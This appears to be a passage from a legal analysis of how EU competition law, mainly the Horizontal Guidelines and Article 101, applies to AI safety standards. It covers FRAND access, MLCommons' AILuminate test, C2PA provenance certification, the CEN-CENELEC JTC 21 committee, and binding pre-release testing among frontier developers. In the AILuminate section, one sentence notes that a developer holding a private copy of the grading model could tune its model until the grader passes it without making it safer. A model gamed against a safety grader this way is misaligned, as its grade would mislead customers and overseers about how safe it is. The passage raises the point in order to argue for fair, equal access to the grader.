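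The second argument seems stronger for standards on misuse or loss of control. A standard for data centres' energy or water use would fit the sustainability rule easily. Developers with a binding safety standard could still cite paragraph 549 as evidence that the Commission does not consider every binding minimum harmful, but the rule may not protect them.

Even if it did apply, the sixth condition could be difficult to meet. Leading developers would probably have a combined market share above 20%, so they would have to show that the standard had no significant effect on price or quality. A few weeks of testing might add little to the price of a subscription, but a filter that stopped legitimate researchers from asking about viruses could significantly reduce quality for them. A rule that limited how much of a product members could supply would fall outside the definition of a sustainability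 standard (paragraph 538).

Under the second condition, companies that stay out must remain free to sell products that meet the legal requirements, even if those products fall short of the new standard. This also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Five developers could commit to blocking requests for help with biological weapons, but they could not impose that rule on a sixth.

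## What must outsiders be given, and at what price?

A developer may be unable to follow a consortium's standard because the standard requires a method that a rival has patented, or a grade on a test that only the consortium can run. The fourth condition in paragraph 451 of the Horizontal Guidelines, effective access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, addresses this problem.

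Under paragraph 465, the European Commission considers a standard likely to restrict competition if outsiders cannot get the specification or the necessary intellectual property on such terms. However, limited access may do no harm if products that do not follow the standard compete effectively with those that do.

### Patents and the FRAND promise

A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can comply without using the patented invention. Its owner has a reason to keep the licence price low while the drafters are still choosing between technologies, but loses that reason once the industry has committed to the standard.

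Under paragraph 456, participants who want their technology in the standard should commit, before the choice of technology is final, to license their essential patents to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The commitment should be written and irrevocable. If they sell a patent, they must make sure that the buyer takes over the commitment. Owners may exclude a technology from the standard, and therefore from the commitment, but only at an early stage.

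Participants should also disclose in good faith which of their patents may be essential (paragraph 457), though they need not search their whole portfolio and certify that it contains nothing relevant. The Guidelines cite the *Rambus* case, in which the Commission suspected that an American designer of memory chips had hidden its patents while an industry body was drafting memory standards and had later claimed royalties from manufacturers that could no longer switch. In December 2009 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Rambus to cap its royalties, without finding an infringement.

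A standards developer can sometimes omit a disclosure rule. In one of the Guidelines' examples, a private body doesn't ask for disclosure because many patents cover every technology it could choose. The Commission sees no likely harm, since the participants must license on FRAND terms, anyone in the industry can join, and several such bodies compete.

The Guidelines set no formula for a FRAND price. Under paragraph 460, the fee should bear a reasonable relationship to the economic value of the patented technology, regardless of how well the final product sells. A court might look at what the owner charged before the standard existed, or at the price of the next best alternative. An independent expert can help establish whether the patent is essential. The standards developer does not have to check its participants' prices (paragraph 459), and the parties can take disputes to court or arbitration.

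In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), Huawei had promised to license a patent essential to 4G phones on FRAND terms, then asked a German court to stop ZTE from using it. The Court of Justice held that such a promise creates a legitimate expectation that the owner will grant a licence, so a refusal may be an abuse of a dominant position under Article 102. Before asking for an injunction, the owner must warn the other company and, if that company wants a licence, make a specific written offer that states the royalty. The other company must then respond promptly and in good faith. The promise therefore limits the owner's power to exclude others, but the companies still negotiate the price.

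If a standards developer requires free licences, or charges only a one-off nominal fee, the Commission considers patent disclosure irrelevant. This lighter rule will suit many AI safety standards. But a royalty-free policy can still draw scrutiny from the Commission. The Alliance for Open Media, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, writes the AV1 video format and licenses it without royalties. The Commission opened a preliminary inquiry into the Alliance's licence terms and closed it in 2023 without deciding whether the terms were lawful.

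Large buyers of a technology could use a royalty-free rule to set its price at zero. Suppose frontier developers choose a small company's monitoring software for their standard and insist on a free licence. The developers earn their money from models, so they lose little, but the small company has nothing else to sell. A modest royalty might be fairer to the company and give it a reason to keep improving the software.

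### Why the telecoms model fits AI safety only in part

An AI developer may have the complete text of a safety standard and still need someone else to test its model, whereas a phone maker with the specification and the patent licences can build a compliant phone on its own. Many safety practices, such as reporting incidents, may involve no patents.

Owning no patents does not exempt the developers who control a standard from the access condition. A footnote in the Guidelines applies the same principles to other intellectual property that gives its owner effective control over the use of a standard, which could include copyright in test questions or a trade mark for certified models. If the test questions are hidden, non-discriminatory access has to mean access to a testing service, since a licence to copy the questions would defeat their purpose.

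| What a developer needs | What FRAND terms would mean |
|---|---|
| The text of the standard | Everyone can get the full text at the same time, free or for a modest charge |
| A patented method | Any developer can get a licence, at a price that reflects the method's value and not its place in the standard |
| Private test prompts | No developer sees them, and all have the same practice material and the same right to take the test |
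| The grading model | The same version judges everyone, and developers can challenge its mistakes |
| An approved evaluator | Any competent evaluator can win approval, and members cannot jump the queue |
| The right to use a mark | Any model that passes can carry it, whether or not its developer is a member |

The grading model is an AI system that labels a tested model's answers as safe or unsafe. A consortium member with a private copy could adjust its own model until the grader labeled its answers safe, which might not make the model any safer. The consortium should therefore give the grader to every developer or to none.

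Waiting time matters as much as price. If an evaluator can test two models a month and the consortium's members have booked the next six months, an outsider cannot get its model certified in that time, even if it can afford the fee. A fair scheme would allocate test slots by date of application or reserve some for non-members.

The text of a standard raises fewer problems. Standards developers can in principle charge for it, although special rules on free access apply to harmonised standards, which formal standards bodies write to support EU law.

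### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots run by MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, which keeps one set of prompts hidden and another public for practice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each set has 12,000 prompts per language, divided equally among 12 types of hazard. Grades run from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most depend on how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers compared with small, openly available reference models. MLCommons offers the test in English and French and is working on Chinese and Hindi. It labels the test version 1.0 on its overview page and version 1.1 in its FAQ.

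MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to take the test:

| Test | Prompts | Grading model | Can the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open licence | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

Developers do not have to hand over their code, because MLCommons only sends prompts to their chatbots and reads the answers. MLCommons does not share the data used to train its grading model with anyone, including its own members.

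Developers will find it difficult to challenge a grade because they receive only the final report from the official test and cannot see which answers failed. The top grade requires fewer than 0.1% unsafe answers, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000, so a dozen mistakes by the grading model could keep a flawless chatbot from receiving it. MLCommons acknowledges that the grading model can make mistakes, and has adapted it mainly to avoid passing unsafe answers while limiting how often it fails safe ones.

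A developer that disagrees with its official grade can contact MLCommons, which offers to investigate if that grade differs significantly from the practice grade. This is reasonable for a voluntary benchmark. But if customers refused to buy chatbots without a high grade, developers would need an independent reviewer who could read the disputed answers and correct the grade.

MLCommons has changed its rules on who can be tested. For the launch, it chose the companies of greatest public interest and usually tested one advanced and one cheaper model from each. It also offered to include its sponsors in the public results. It later announced a selection policy that aims to cover as much of the market as possible while giving developers notice and a practice test. Other developers can request a test through an online form. If an AILuminate grade became necessary for selling chatbots, a preference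 for sponsors or famous companies would be hard to defend as non-discriminatory.

None of these pages states a price for the official test. MLCommons' *Get Involved* does list membership dues, which were due to rise in June 2025:

- Companies with 500 or more full-time employees paid $90,000 a year, plus a one-time initiation fee of the same amount.
- Companies with 10 to 499 employees paid $18,000 a year, plus $18,000 on joining.
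- Organisations with fewer than 10 employees could join free as observers if the board approved.

Anyone can join the working group that develops AILuminate without paying dues, so the dues do not restrict who can take part in the drafting. It is less clear whether they restrict access to testing. The membership page lists "benchmark submissions and public results" as a benefit for paying members, while the FAQ invites companies and individuals in general to ask for a test. MLCommons could settle this by publishing a price for the official test and saying whether non-members can take it. If a developer had to become a paying member to get a grade, an authority would probably treat the dues as part of the price of access.

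According to its membership page, MLCommons also limits companies on US export control lists to its open projects. A foreign developer on such a list might not get equal access even if MLCommons wanted to provide it.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* grant no licence to use the AILuminate trade mark, but they let companies state an official grade as a fact, with details such as the version and language. They prohibit publishing practice results, so developers cannot advertise unverified grades. They also prohibit comparisons with results from other benchmarks. Such comparisons can mislead because the tests measure different things. But if AILuminate became the dominant test, the rule could protect it from competition, since developers could not use their results to show customers where a rival test was stricter.

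As long as developers and customers can choose other tests, these gaps probably have little effect on competition. They would matter much more if the leading developers agreed not to release any chatbot without a good AILuminate grade.

### Content provenance

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for signed records of origin, which it calls Content Credentials. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, companies can implement the specification without paying a licence fee or joining the coalition. Version 2.3 is dated 5 January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

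These promises have a legal basis in the coalition's membership agreement, which uses a template from the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit that hosts standards projects. Members license the text they contribute under a Creative Commons licence, so others can copy and adapt the text if they credit the source. They license their essential patents royalty-free, under the World Wide Web Consortium's patent policy. Anyone who acquires such a patent must honour the promise, and members that leave remain bound by commitments already made.

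This nearly matches paragraph 456, except that a member can exclude a patent by written notice at any time before the coalition adopts the specification, whereas the Commission expects exclusions at an early stage. A member could therefore wait until the drafters had built a whole version around its invention. The chair must publish the notice, which must identify the patent, so the drafters would at least have a chance to find an alternative before adoption. The agreement does not bind patent owners that never joined.

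Besides a free specification, a company needs a certificate, because every credential carries a digital signature that others won't trust without one. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that approved reading software must check whether the certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list. Approved products that create credentials must use a certificate from a listed issuer.

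To get a trusted signature, a company must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* says that applicants sign a legal agreement and supply evidence such as diagrams and documentation. C2PA froze its interim trust list for early products on 1 January 2026, and the programme is now the way into the official system. If newspapers and social networks came to reject images without a trusted signature, an image generator's access to the market would depend on passing the programme.

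Passing may become more expensive. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk on the programme, describes a plan to start with applicants' own statements about their infrastructure and move towards independent attestation. Independent checks would make the list more reliable, but small companies would find them harder to afford.

Competition between issuers helps keep down the price of C2PA certificates. Any certificate issuer that meets C2PA's published policy can join the trust list (C2PA, 2025), and each issuer sets its own fees. One of them, SSL.com, advertises free certificates in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*. An AI consortium could do the same by approving all evaluators that meet its published criteria and letting them compete on price.

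Only C2PA's own programme decides whether a product conforms, so no such competition exists for that decision. The coalition's steering committee, whose first members included Adobe and Microsoft, governs the project. Under its charter, appeals against the committee's decisions go back to the chair and the committee itself. A company whose product competes with a committee member's might reasonably want an independent appeal, which the ship classification societies promised in their commitments.

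### Exclusive rights to test

Paragraph 484 allows exclusive testing rights only for a good reason, such as start-up costs, and the tester must be able to justify its fee by the cost of testing. A patent licence, by contrast, can cost much more than the owner spent on the invention, because the Commission looks at the patent's value and considers cost-based methods poorly suited to patents. An AI consortium that runs the test itself also cannot rely on paragraph 459, which leaves pricing to patent owners, because the consortium sets the price of the test.

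AI developers could also justify having only one tester by arguing that each additional laboratory with a copy of the hidden questions increases the risk of a leak. The Commission mentions start-up costs only as an example of a valid reason, so it might accept this one. The argument is weaker if each laboratory can write its own questions to a common specification. Someone would then have to check that the tests were equally difficult, or developers would take their models to the most lenient laboratory.

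The Dutch crane case concerned SCK, a foundation that certified crane hire companies and had close links to FNK, the industry's trade association. SCK defended its ban on hiring from uncertified companies as a way to guarantee safety and quality. In 1995 the Commission found that the ban infringed the competition rules because the scheme was not open enough and did not accept equivalent guarantees, so companies that could have shown they were safe in another way still lost work.

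### How a flat fee affects a small developer

Suppose a consortium requires a new certificate for every release of a model, and only one laboratory can issue it. The laboratory charges everyone €50,000, made up of €20,000 for running the test and €30,000 towards the cost of building it. These figures are invented.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | €2 million | €10 billion |
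| Releases a year | 12 | 4 |
| Annual certification fees | €600,000 | €200,000 |
| Fees as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.002% |

The small developer pays three times as much in total because it releases smaller updates more often. It would probably have to release less often, raise its prices or sell without a certificate, while the expense would barely affect the large developer.

The extra €30,000 charge is the easiest part of the fee to challenge. If the test cost €9 million to build and the laboratory certifies 100 models a year, the charge recovers that cost in three years. After that, start-up costs no longer justify the charge or the laboratory's exclusive right.

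With a fee of €20,000, the small developer would still pay €240,000 a year, or 12% of its revenue. The fee would match the cost of the test and be the same for everyone, so it would be hard to call excessive or discriminatory. The Guidelines do not require that every company be able to afford certification.

The developer would have a better argument against the number of tests. Under paragraph 482, a standard should cover no more than its aim requires, and a minor update may not need a full test. If the laboratory could check such an update for €2,000, the small developer would pay €42,000 a year, or 2.1% of its revenue, for one full test and 11 short ones. The consortium would need a reliable way to tell minor updates from major ones, since a small change in training can sometimes weaken a safeguard.

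Another solution is to charge small developers less. MLCommons' dues work this way, but they rise in fixed steps that can be large. At the listed rates, a company with nine employees paid nothing, while one with ten paid $36,000 in its first year. A fee set as a percentage of revenue would avoid these jumps, but a very large developer might then pay far more than its test cost and could object under paragraph 484. It is safer to charge nobody more than the cost of the test and to fund small developers' discounts from membership dues or public grants.

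## Is a formal standards body safer than an industry consortium?

Developers who want a common safety standard can write it in their own consortium or take the work to a formal standards body, such as CEN or CENELEC, the two European organisations through which national standards institutes cooperate. Paragraph 451 of the Horizontal Guidelines sets the same four conditions for both routes. A formal body usually starts closer to meeting them because it already has rules on voting, comments and drafts, which a new consortium has to write. But a formal body is not immune from Article 101, and its procedures take years.

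### When competition law applies to a standards body

The Guidelines exclude standards prepared in the exercise of public powers (paragraph 437), but this does not exempt every official body. The recognised European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) are subject to competition law so far as they act as undertakings or associations of undertakings.

The exclusion rests on the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Selex Sistemi Integrati v Commission & Eurocontrol* (2009). Eurocontrol, an international organisation that European states set up for air navigation safety, writes standards for air traffic equipment. Selex, an Italian maker of such equipment, complained in 1997 that Eurocontrol was abusing a dominant position. Eurocontrol bought prototypes of new systems, and Selex argued that the contracts could give the suppliers a monopoly once those systems became the standard.

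The Court of Justice held that neither preparing nor adopting standards was an economic activity for Eurocontrol, because the states had entrusted both tasks to it by treaty and both served air safety. It rejected a lower court's view that adopting standards was a legislative task but preparing them was separable from Eurocontrol's public duties. Selex lost because the competition rules did not apply to Eurocontrol's standards work.

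Under *Selex*, drafting a standard can be as much a public task as adopting it. If governments created an international AI safety agency and told it to write tests for dangerous models, the agency's drafting would probably also fall outside Article 101.

It is harder to say whether CEN is an undertaking. The European Commission asks it to write certain standards, and some of them have legal effects, which suggests a public function. But in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission described standardisation as private, market-driven and independently run. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Because CEN has a product to sell, it looks more like an undertaking than Eurocontrol did.

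Companies that send experts to CEN's meetings, including AI developers, are undertakings however CEN itself is classified. Article 101 therefore applies to them if they use a committee to agree on prices or keep out a rival.

### A failed challenge to a cement standard

EMC Development, a Swedish company, had a new method of producing cement. In April 2000, nineteen national standards bodies adopted a cement standard that a CEN committee had written at the Commission's request. Cements that met the standard could carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. EMC complained that the makers of Portland cement, the established product, had used their trade association and CEN to create a standard that shut out competing products.

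The Commission rejected the complaint in 2005, and EMC went to court. The European Court of Justice ended the case in 2011 (*EMC Development AB v European Commission*), nine years after the Commission registered the complaint. EMC had argued that standards exist to organise a market artificially, so the law should presume that they infringe the competition rules. The Court replied that EU law does not presume that harmonised standards (those that support EU legislation) are generally incompatible with competition law, or that such a standard is binding because it can influence trade.

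The lower court, the General Court, also found EMC's evidence insufficient. EMC had not proved that the trade association and the committee's chair had worked together to favour Portland cement, or that the standard had changed the market. The Commission argued that buyers preferred Portland cement for other reasons.

The judgments do not establish that the cement standard was lawful. The General Court asked only whether the Commission had made a clear error in rejecting the complaint, and the Commission has no duty to investigate every complaint it receives. EMC also argued that unregulated side groups had influenced the standard and that nobody had invited EMC to the discussions, but the General Court refused to consider these points because EMC had raised them too late. It is therefore unclear how much informal work behind the scenes a formal body can allow before its procedure stops being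 open.

An AI start-up challenging a CEN standard should expect similar difficulties. It would need specific evidence of exclusion, such as a technical finding in its favour that the committee ignored without explanation. Even if it won after nine years, the models in dispute would have gone out of use long before.

The European Commission judged the cement standard under its 2001 guidelines, which stated that standards from recognised bodies with open, transparent and non-discriminatory procedures would normally not restrict competition. The 2023 chapter on standardisation contains no such sentence. CEN can still rely on its procedures, but a consortium can also rely on its own if they are equally good.

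### The four conditions compared

The main formal committee for AI in Europe is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its international counterpart is SC 42, a joint committee of the standards organisations ISO and IEC.

| Body | Who can take part in drafting | Condition most open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards institutes appoint | Transparency: the public cannot see who the experts work for |
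| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts whom national standards institutes appoint | Participation: small organisations struggle to afford it |
| ETSI | Companies and other organisations that join directly | Transparency, if it again keeps technical content secret as it did with TETRA |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers that pass its membership test | Participation |
| MLCommons | Anyone, in the AILuminate working group | Access to the official test |
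| C2PA | Coalition members | Access to certification, with no independent appeal |

JTC 21 is more open to participants than the Forum because it has no test of size or technical capability. A company with an office in Germany can join the German standards institute, pay its fee and ask to be part of the national delegation. A developer that sells its models in Europe but has no office there has no equally obvious way to take part, even though it competes in the market that the standard affects. It may find an open working group at MLCommons easier to join.

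National delegations vote on JTC 21's drafts. This is an objective rule, but it can favour multinationals, since a company may join the national standards institute of every country where it has a branch. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation of corporate influence by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries voice similar opinions and then found that they all had the same line manager. One anecdote cannot establish how often this happens, but if it were common, a rival could argue that the voting procedure is not neutral in practice.

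The formal bodies' record on transparency is mixed. CEN and CENELEC publish a work programme, and their rules require a public enquiry on each draft European standard before the final vote. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national institute. JTC 21 went further than most committees in 2024, when its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of several dozen work items, a step he called highly unusual.

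Outsiders cannot see the working documents, the minutes or the list of participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that anyone can register with a national institute and ask to take part, and so gain access to these papers, but an expert from a non-profit told CEO that this had taken nine months. Even on the internal platform, the list of experts shows which national institute appointed them but not who employs them.

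Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. Her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration by the Commission, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

The secrecy about names probably does not breach paragraph 453, which concerns whether stakeholders can follow the work, but it makes abuse harder to detect. A start-up that suspects its rivals of coordinating across several delegations cannot check who sent the delegates. The Forum's membership is public, so anyone can see whose interests it represents.

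Formal bodies and consortia can both easily meet the third condition, since their standards are normally voluntary. A formal body may have less power to put informal pressure on developers to comply. CEN's members are national institutes, for example, so CEN cannot expel an AI developer for ignoring a standard or cut it off from shared warnings about threats.

### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who took part in JTC 21 and found 143:

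- 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total;
- 23, or 16%, came from academia and think tanks;
- 13, or 9%, came from civil society.

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US corporations. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei each had four current employees on the list. More than half of the company representatives were European, but most European companies had only one.

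The Commission told the group in January 2025 that more than 200 experts had registered, so the count missed at least about 50. It agreed that industry was in the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But a year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to a questionnaire JTC 21 launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee.

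The two counts may conflict less than they appear to. On the extreme assumption that none of the missing experts worked for industry, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would be about 39% of 200. The questionnaire's results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied or whether "independent" includes consultants with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory's method could overstate industry's share if company employees and consultants are keener than others to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, though the group saw no reason to assume such a bias.

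CEN and CENELEC gave no figures in their reply, which the Commission attached to its answer. They cited their public enquiry and efforts they said went beyond the usual, including a website for JTC 21 and the union confederation's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The committee's secretariat had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants.

The national committees matter at least as much, because they decide how each delegation votes. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. Industry also had more than half the places in France and the UK, whose institute still takes part in European standardisation. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in the UK. Fewer people may do the work than are listed as members. An officer of one national committee said that about 20 people followed it and at most five wrote the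 standards.

Small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers each have an organisation that receives EU money to take part. The trade union confederation receives €366,000 a year on average and the consumer body ANEC €1.37 million, for all their standards work and not only AI. None of these organisations has a vote, but they have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards, for example, runs the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

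There are fewer figures for SC 42, so Corporate Europe Observatory relied on a 2004 study of ISO, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. It also reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups.

These figures matter more for legitimacy than for competition law. Paragraph 452 protects competitors' right to take part, and a committee made up entirely of companies could satisfy it if every rival could join. A shortage of trade unionists does not by itself restrict competition. But the public has good reason to care who writes a standard with legal force, and on legitimacy JTC 21 is still well ahead of the Frontier Model Forum, where only developers of frontier models can be members.

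### What a harmonised standard adds

A consortium can publish a good standard, but it cannot give companies the legal benefit of a harmonised one. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, sets out how a standard acquires that status:

1. The Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard that supports a particular law.
2. The standards body drafts and adopts it.
3. The Commission checks it against the law and the request.
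4. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can object if they think the standard falls short. The Regulation also requires the standards bodies to encourage small companies and public-interest groups to take part, and report each year on how they did so.

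In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish case about defective building stone, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it, and that the Commission must monitor its preparation in detail. Commission officials now observe JTC 21's meetings. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. No public authority checks a consortium's work in this way unless the consortium asks it to.

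In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free copies of harmonised standards, which national institutes normally sell. The Court held that people must be able to read the law that applies to them, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing these standards. The ruling largely settles access to the text of harmonised standards, but it does not affect the price of patents or tests.

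The ruling also leaves unclear whether the public has a right to see documents from the drafting stage. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that the public therefore has no right to the draft, the minutes or the list of participants. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court has not ruled on minutes and lists.

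Harmonised status makes a standard more attractive to customers and so harder for companies to ignore, but under *EMC Development* it does not make the standard legally binding. Companies can still show compliance by other means, although this is usually more work.

Frontier developers cannot get much of this benefit yet. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The request covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. The Act relies instead on a code of practice for general-purpose models. A standard for testing whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon would therefore gain no presumption of conformity from JTC 21's current work.

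### How late the European standards have run

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. By 12 February 2026, it had not published a reference to any of them. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned by the delay and had urged the two bodies to act. It was considering guidance to fill the gap, but had no plans at that stage to write "common specifications", which the AI Act allows as a substitute for standards.

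One dispute alone delayed JTC 21's work by more than a year. Large technology companies wanted it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. Risk also means risk to the organisation in the ISO standard, but risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. The Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable, and JTC 21 began writing its own.

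Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had welcomed the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The group offers no direct evidence for this. The disagreement about risk was real in any case, and settling it was part of the committee's job.

JTC 21 presented a new schedule in late 2025, with strict time limits for resolving comments. In 2026, the EU amended the law to postpone the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed those for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies no longer face duties in 2026 without a standard to follow, but the delay does not make the committee work faster.

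Consortia are much quicker than formal standards bodies, as the Frontier Model Forum's many issue briefs show. The comparison is uneven, because a brief does not have to go through a public enquiry, a vote of national institutes and a legal review. But a developer that needs a test for a model due next spring cannot wait for all of those. Formal bodies also depend on developers' expertise. The Commission refused to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 because they would have excluded the companies that build AI systems.

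A well-run consortium is probably the better place to start a standard on a fast-moving technical risk. A formal body is better where the subject is stable, the standard will have legal force, or outsiders have good reason to distrust the drafters.

### Can a formal body cure a closed start?

Developers can combine the two routes. Under the procedure for publicly available specifications, an approved consortium submits a finished document to ISO and IEC, whose national members vote on whether to adopt it. Companies and other interested parties can also write a CEN workshop agreement under CEN's rules and approve it themselves, without a vote by the national institutes. A workshop agreement is quicker to produce than a European standard, but it has a lower status and does not give companies a presumption of conformity.

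Much formal standards work already starts from a text written elsewhere, and whoever writes that text sets the starting point for debate. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies.

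Suppose four frontier developers privately write a standard for monitoring AI agents, use it for a year, and then submit it to a formal body, which adopts it after a public vote. If the national institutes could only accept or reject the finished text, a fifth developer with a better monitoring method never had the influence over its content that paragraph 467 addresses. The formal body's approval would not undo that exclusion, and the authority it adds to the standard might make the harm worse.

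Adoption by a formal standards body helps more if the body reconsiders the main choices. The nearest authority is paragraph 470(c), which gives an example of a temporary restriction. The four developers could rely on it if they published an early draft, moved the work to an open committee within a few months and accepted that the committee might replace their method.

Even then, adoption helps only with future conduct. If the four had already persuaded customers to insist on their standard, the fifth developer might have lost a year of sales, and a later vote would not remove its claim for damages. Control over revisions also matters, because a consortium that hands over version 1 but keeps the right to write version 2 has opened the process only for the first version.

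The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how much work it can take to reopen an existing text properly. According to an expert on both committees, JTC 21 agreed to go through the subject line by line, following the international text where it could and departing from it where it had to. That gave competitors and critics a real chance to change the result, but it also took up most of the time that starting from an existing text was meant to save. Developers who expect to seek formal adoption would do better to involve their rivals while the first draft is still easy to change.

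## Can a safety standard that fails a condition still be lawful?

A standard that fails one of the four conditions in paragraph 451 needs an individual assessment in two stages. The party challenging the agreement must first show that it restricts competition. If it does, the agreement is still lawful if the companies prove that its benefits meet the four tests of Article 101(3).

Suppose five AI developers have 85% of EU sales of general-purpose models. They sign a contract to run a common test before each release. The test measures how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon, takes two weeks and costs €1 million. Any competitor can join the drafting, follow the work and use the test on equal terms, and the five may run extra tests of their own. The contract fails only the third condition, because it obliges the five to comply. The figures are invented.

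### Does the contract restrict competition at all?

A duty to comply can be a restriction by object, as it was when Philips and its licensees agreed to make only one type of video recorder. The five can distinguish their contract from that agreement, because they can still sell models of any design and none of them has promised to hold a model back after a bad result. If they point to the test's benefits, the European Commission says an authority must also consider them when it classifies the agreement, provided they are proven, specific to the agreement and significant. The contract's lawfulness would therefore probably depend on its effects.

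To judge the contract's effects, an authority compares the market with what it would have been without the contract. If each developer would have spent ten days on a similar test anyway, the contract delays each release by only four days. But the more testing the five developers would have done anyway, the smaller the safety gain they can later claim.

Under paragraph 472, the relevant market share is that of the products based on the standard. Here that is at least 85%, because the contract binds the five to use the test. The Commission adds that a high share does not necessarily mean that the standard restricts competition, since a standard often works better when more of the industry uses it.

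Competition from outside the standard would be weak. Companies with the remaining 15% of the market could offer models without the test or with a different one, but the five could not. The Commission considers a restriction of competition unlikely when companies that share a sustainability label may also sell products without it, but the five have given up that freedom.

The contract is more likely to be lawful because it covers only one aspect of the product. In one of the Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended fat levels. Publicity will probably lead every manufacturer to follow the recommendation, but the Commission still expects no restrictive effect, because they continue to compete on price, taste and much else. In another example, clothing companies with 85% of EU sales make a binding promise to sell only clothes from producers that pay a minimum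 wage. Studies put the effect on prices between −0.5% and +0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the Commission concludes that Article 101(1) does not apply.

A developer with four releases a year and €4 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the common test. On price alone, the five developers would look much like the clothing companies. But the test also makes customers wait for each new model, a delay that a minimum wage for clothing workers does not cause. The clothing example also assumes intense competition, and five companies with 85% of a market may not compete as hard.

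The five might also call the duty an "ancillary restraint", which is a restriction that a harmless form of cooperation would be impossible without. A restriction does not qualify just because it makes the cooperation easier or more profitable. The argument would probably fail, because consortia already write common tests that nobody has to use.

An authority could reasonably decide either way on the effects. The five would be unwise to rely on winning at this stage, because a binding duty and an 85% share both count against them.

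### Who has to prove what?

*Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) requires the authority or party alleging an infringement to prove it. Companies that claim the exception must prove that it applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union described the burden of proof in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023), a dispute about football competitions. Companies need convincing arguments and evidence on every legal test, and must show the benefits with "a sufficient degree of probability". If their case is strong enough to call for an answer and the other side gives none, a court may treat the burden as met. The five therefore do not have to prove that the safety test will prevent an attack, but a general appeal to safety will not be enough.

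### What would prove a safety gain?

Article 101(3) first requires an efficiency gain, meaning an improvement in production or distribution, or technical or economic progress. This includes better quality as well as lower costs. According to paragraph 475, safety standards can improve products and help customers choose between them. Under paragraph 476, companies that want to enter the market must be able to get the information they need to apply the standard, and here they can.

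For sustainability agreements, the Commission requires gains that are "objective, concrete and verifiable" (paragraph 559). Companies that claim to reduce water pollution, for example, must explain how the agreement does so and estimate by how much. The five should expect a similar demand, and could collect several kinds of evidence:

- They could run the common test on their last 20 models and count the serious weaknesses that their own tests had missed.
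- Independent biologists could try to get dangerous help from a model before and after its developer had fixed those weaknesses. A fall in their success rate from 30% to 5% would be a concrete result that others could check.
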